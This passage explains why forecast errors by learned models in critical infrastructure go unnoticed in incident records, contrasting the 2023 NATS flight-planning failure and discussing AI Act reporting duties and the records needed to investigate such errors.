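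Conventional software failures are often easier to trace than errors in learned digital twins. In August 2023 a flight-planning system at NATS stopped when it received a flight plan containing two locations with the same code. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also stopped, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Investigators could trace the failure to one flight plan and one fault. A forecast that is 5% too low leaves no such trace, because the software has worked as designed.

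Reporting systems also focus on physical failures. The US Department of Energy's form for major power disturbances lists causes such as severe weather, equipment failure and operator action. If a poor forecast led an operator to start too few plants before a cold spell, the completed form might list only the weather or a shortage of generation as the cause.

The absence of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose learned models contributed to five serious failures, and investigators had a 10% chance of recognising the model's part in each. There would be a 59% chance that they missed it in all five. If the chance of recognition were 50%, the chance of missing all five would be 3%.

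Near misses are even less visible. If an operator rejects bad advice and nothing fails, the case may never be reported, although such cases are the best evidence of how often human checks work. Estimating an error rate also requires knowing how many decisions the models influenced.

The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the draft guidelines, they would not have to report an error in an ordinary demand forecast. To investigate such an error, an operator would need to have saved the forecast as it stood when the decision was due, the model version, what the screen showed and the action taken. Investigators could then use those records to rerun the decision with a correct forecast and estimate how much of the loss it would have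 prevented.
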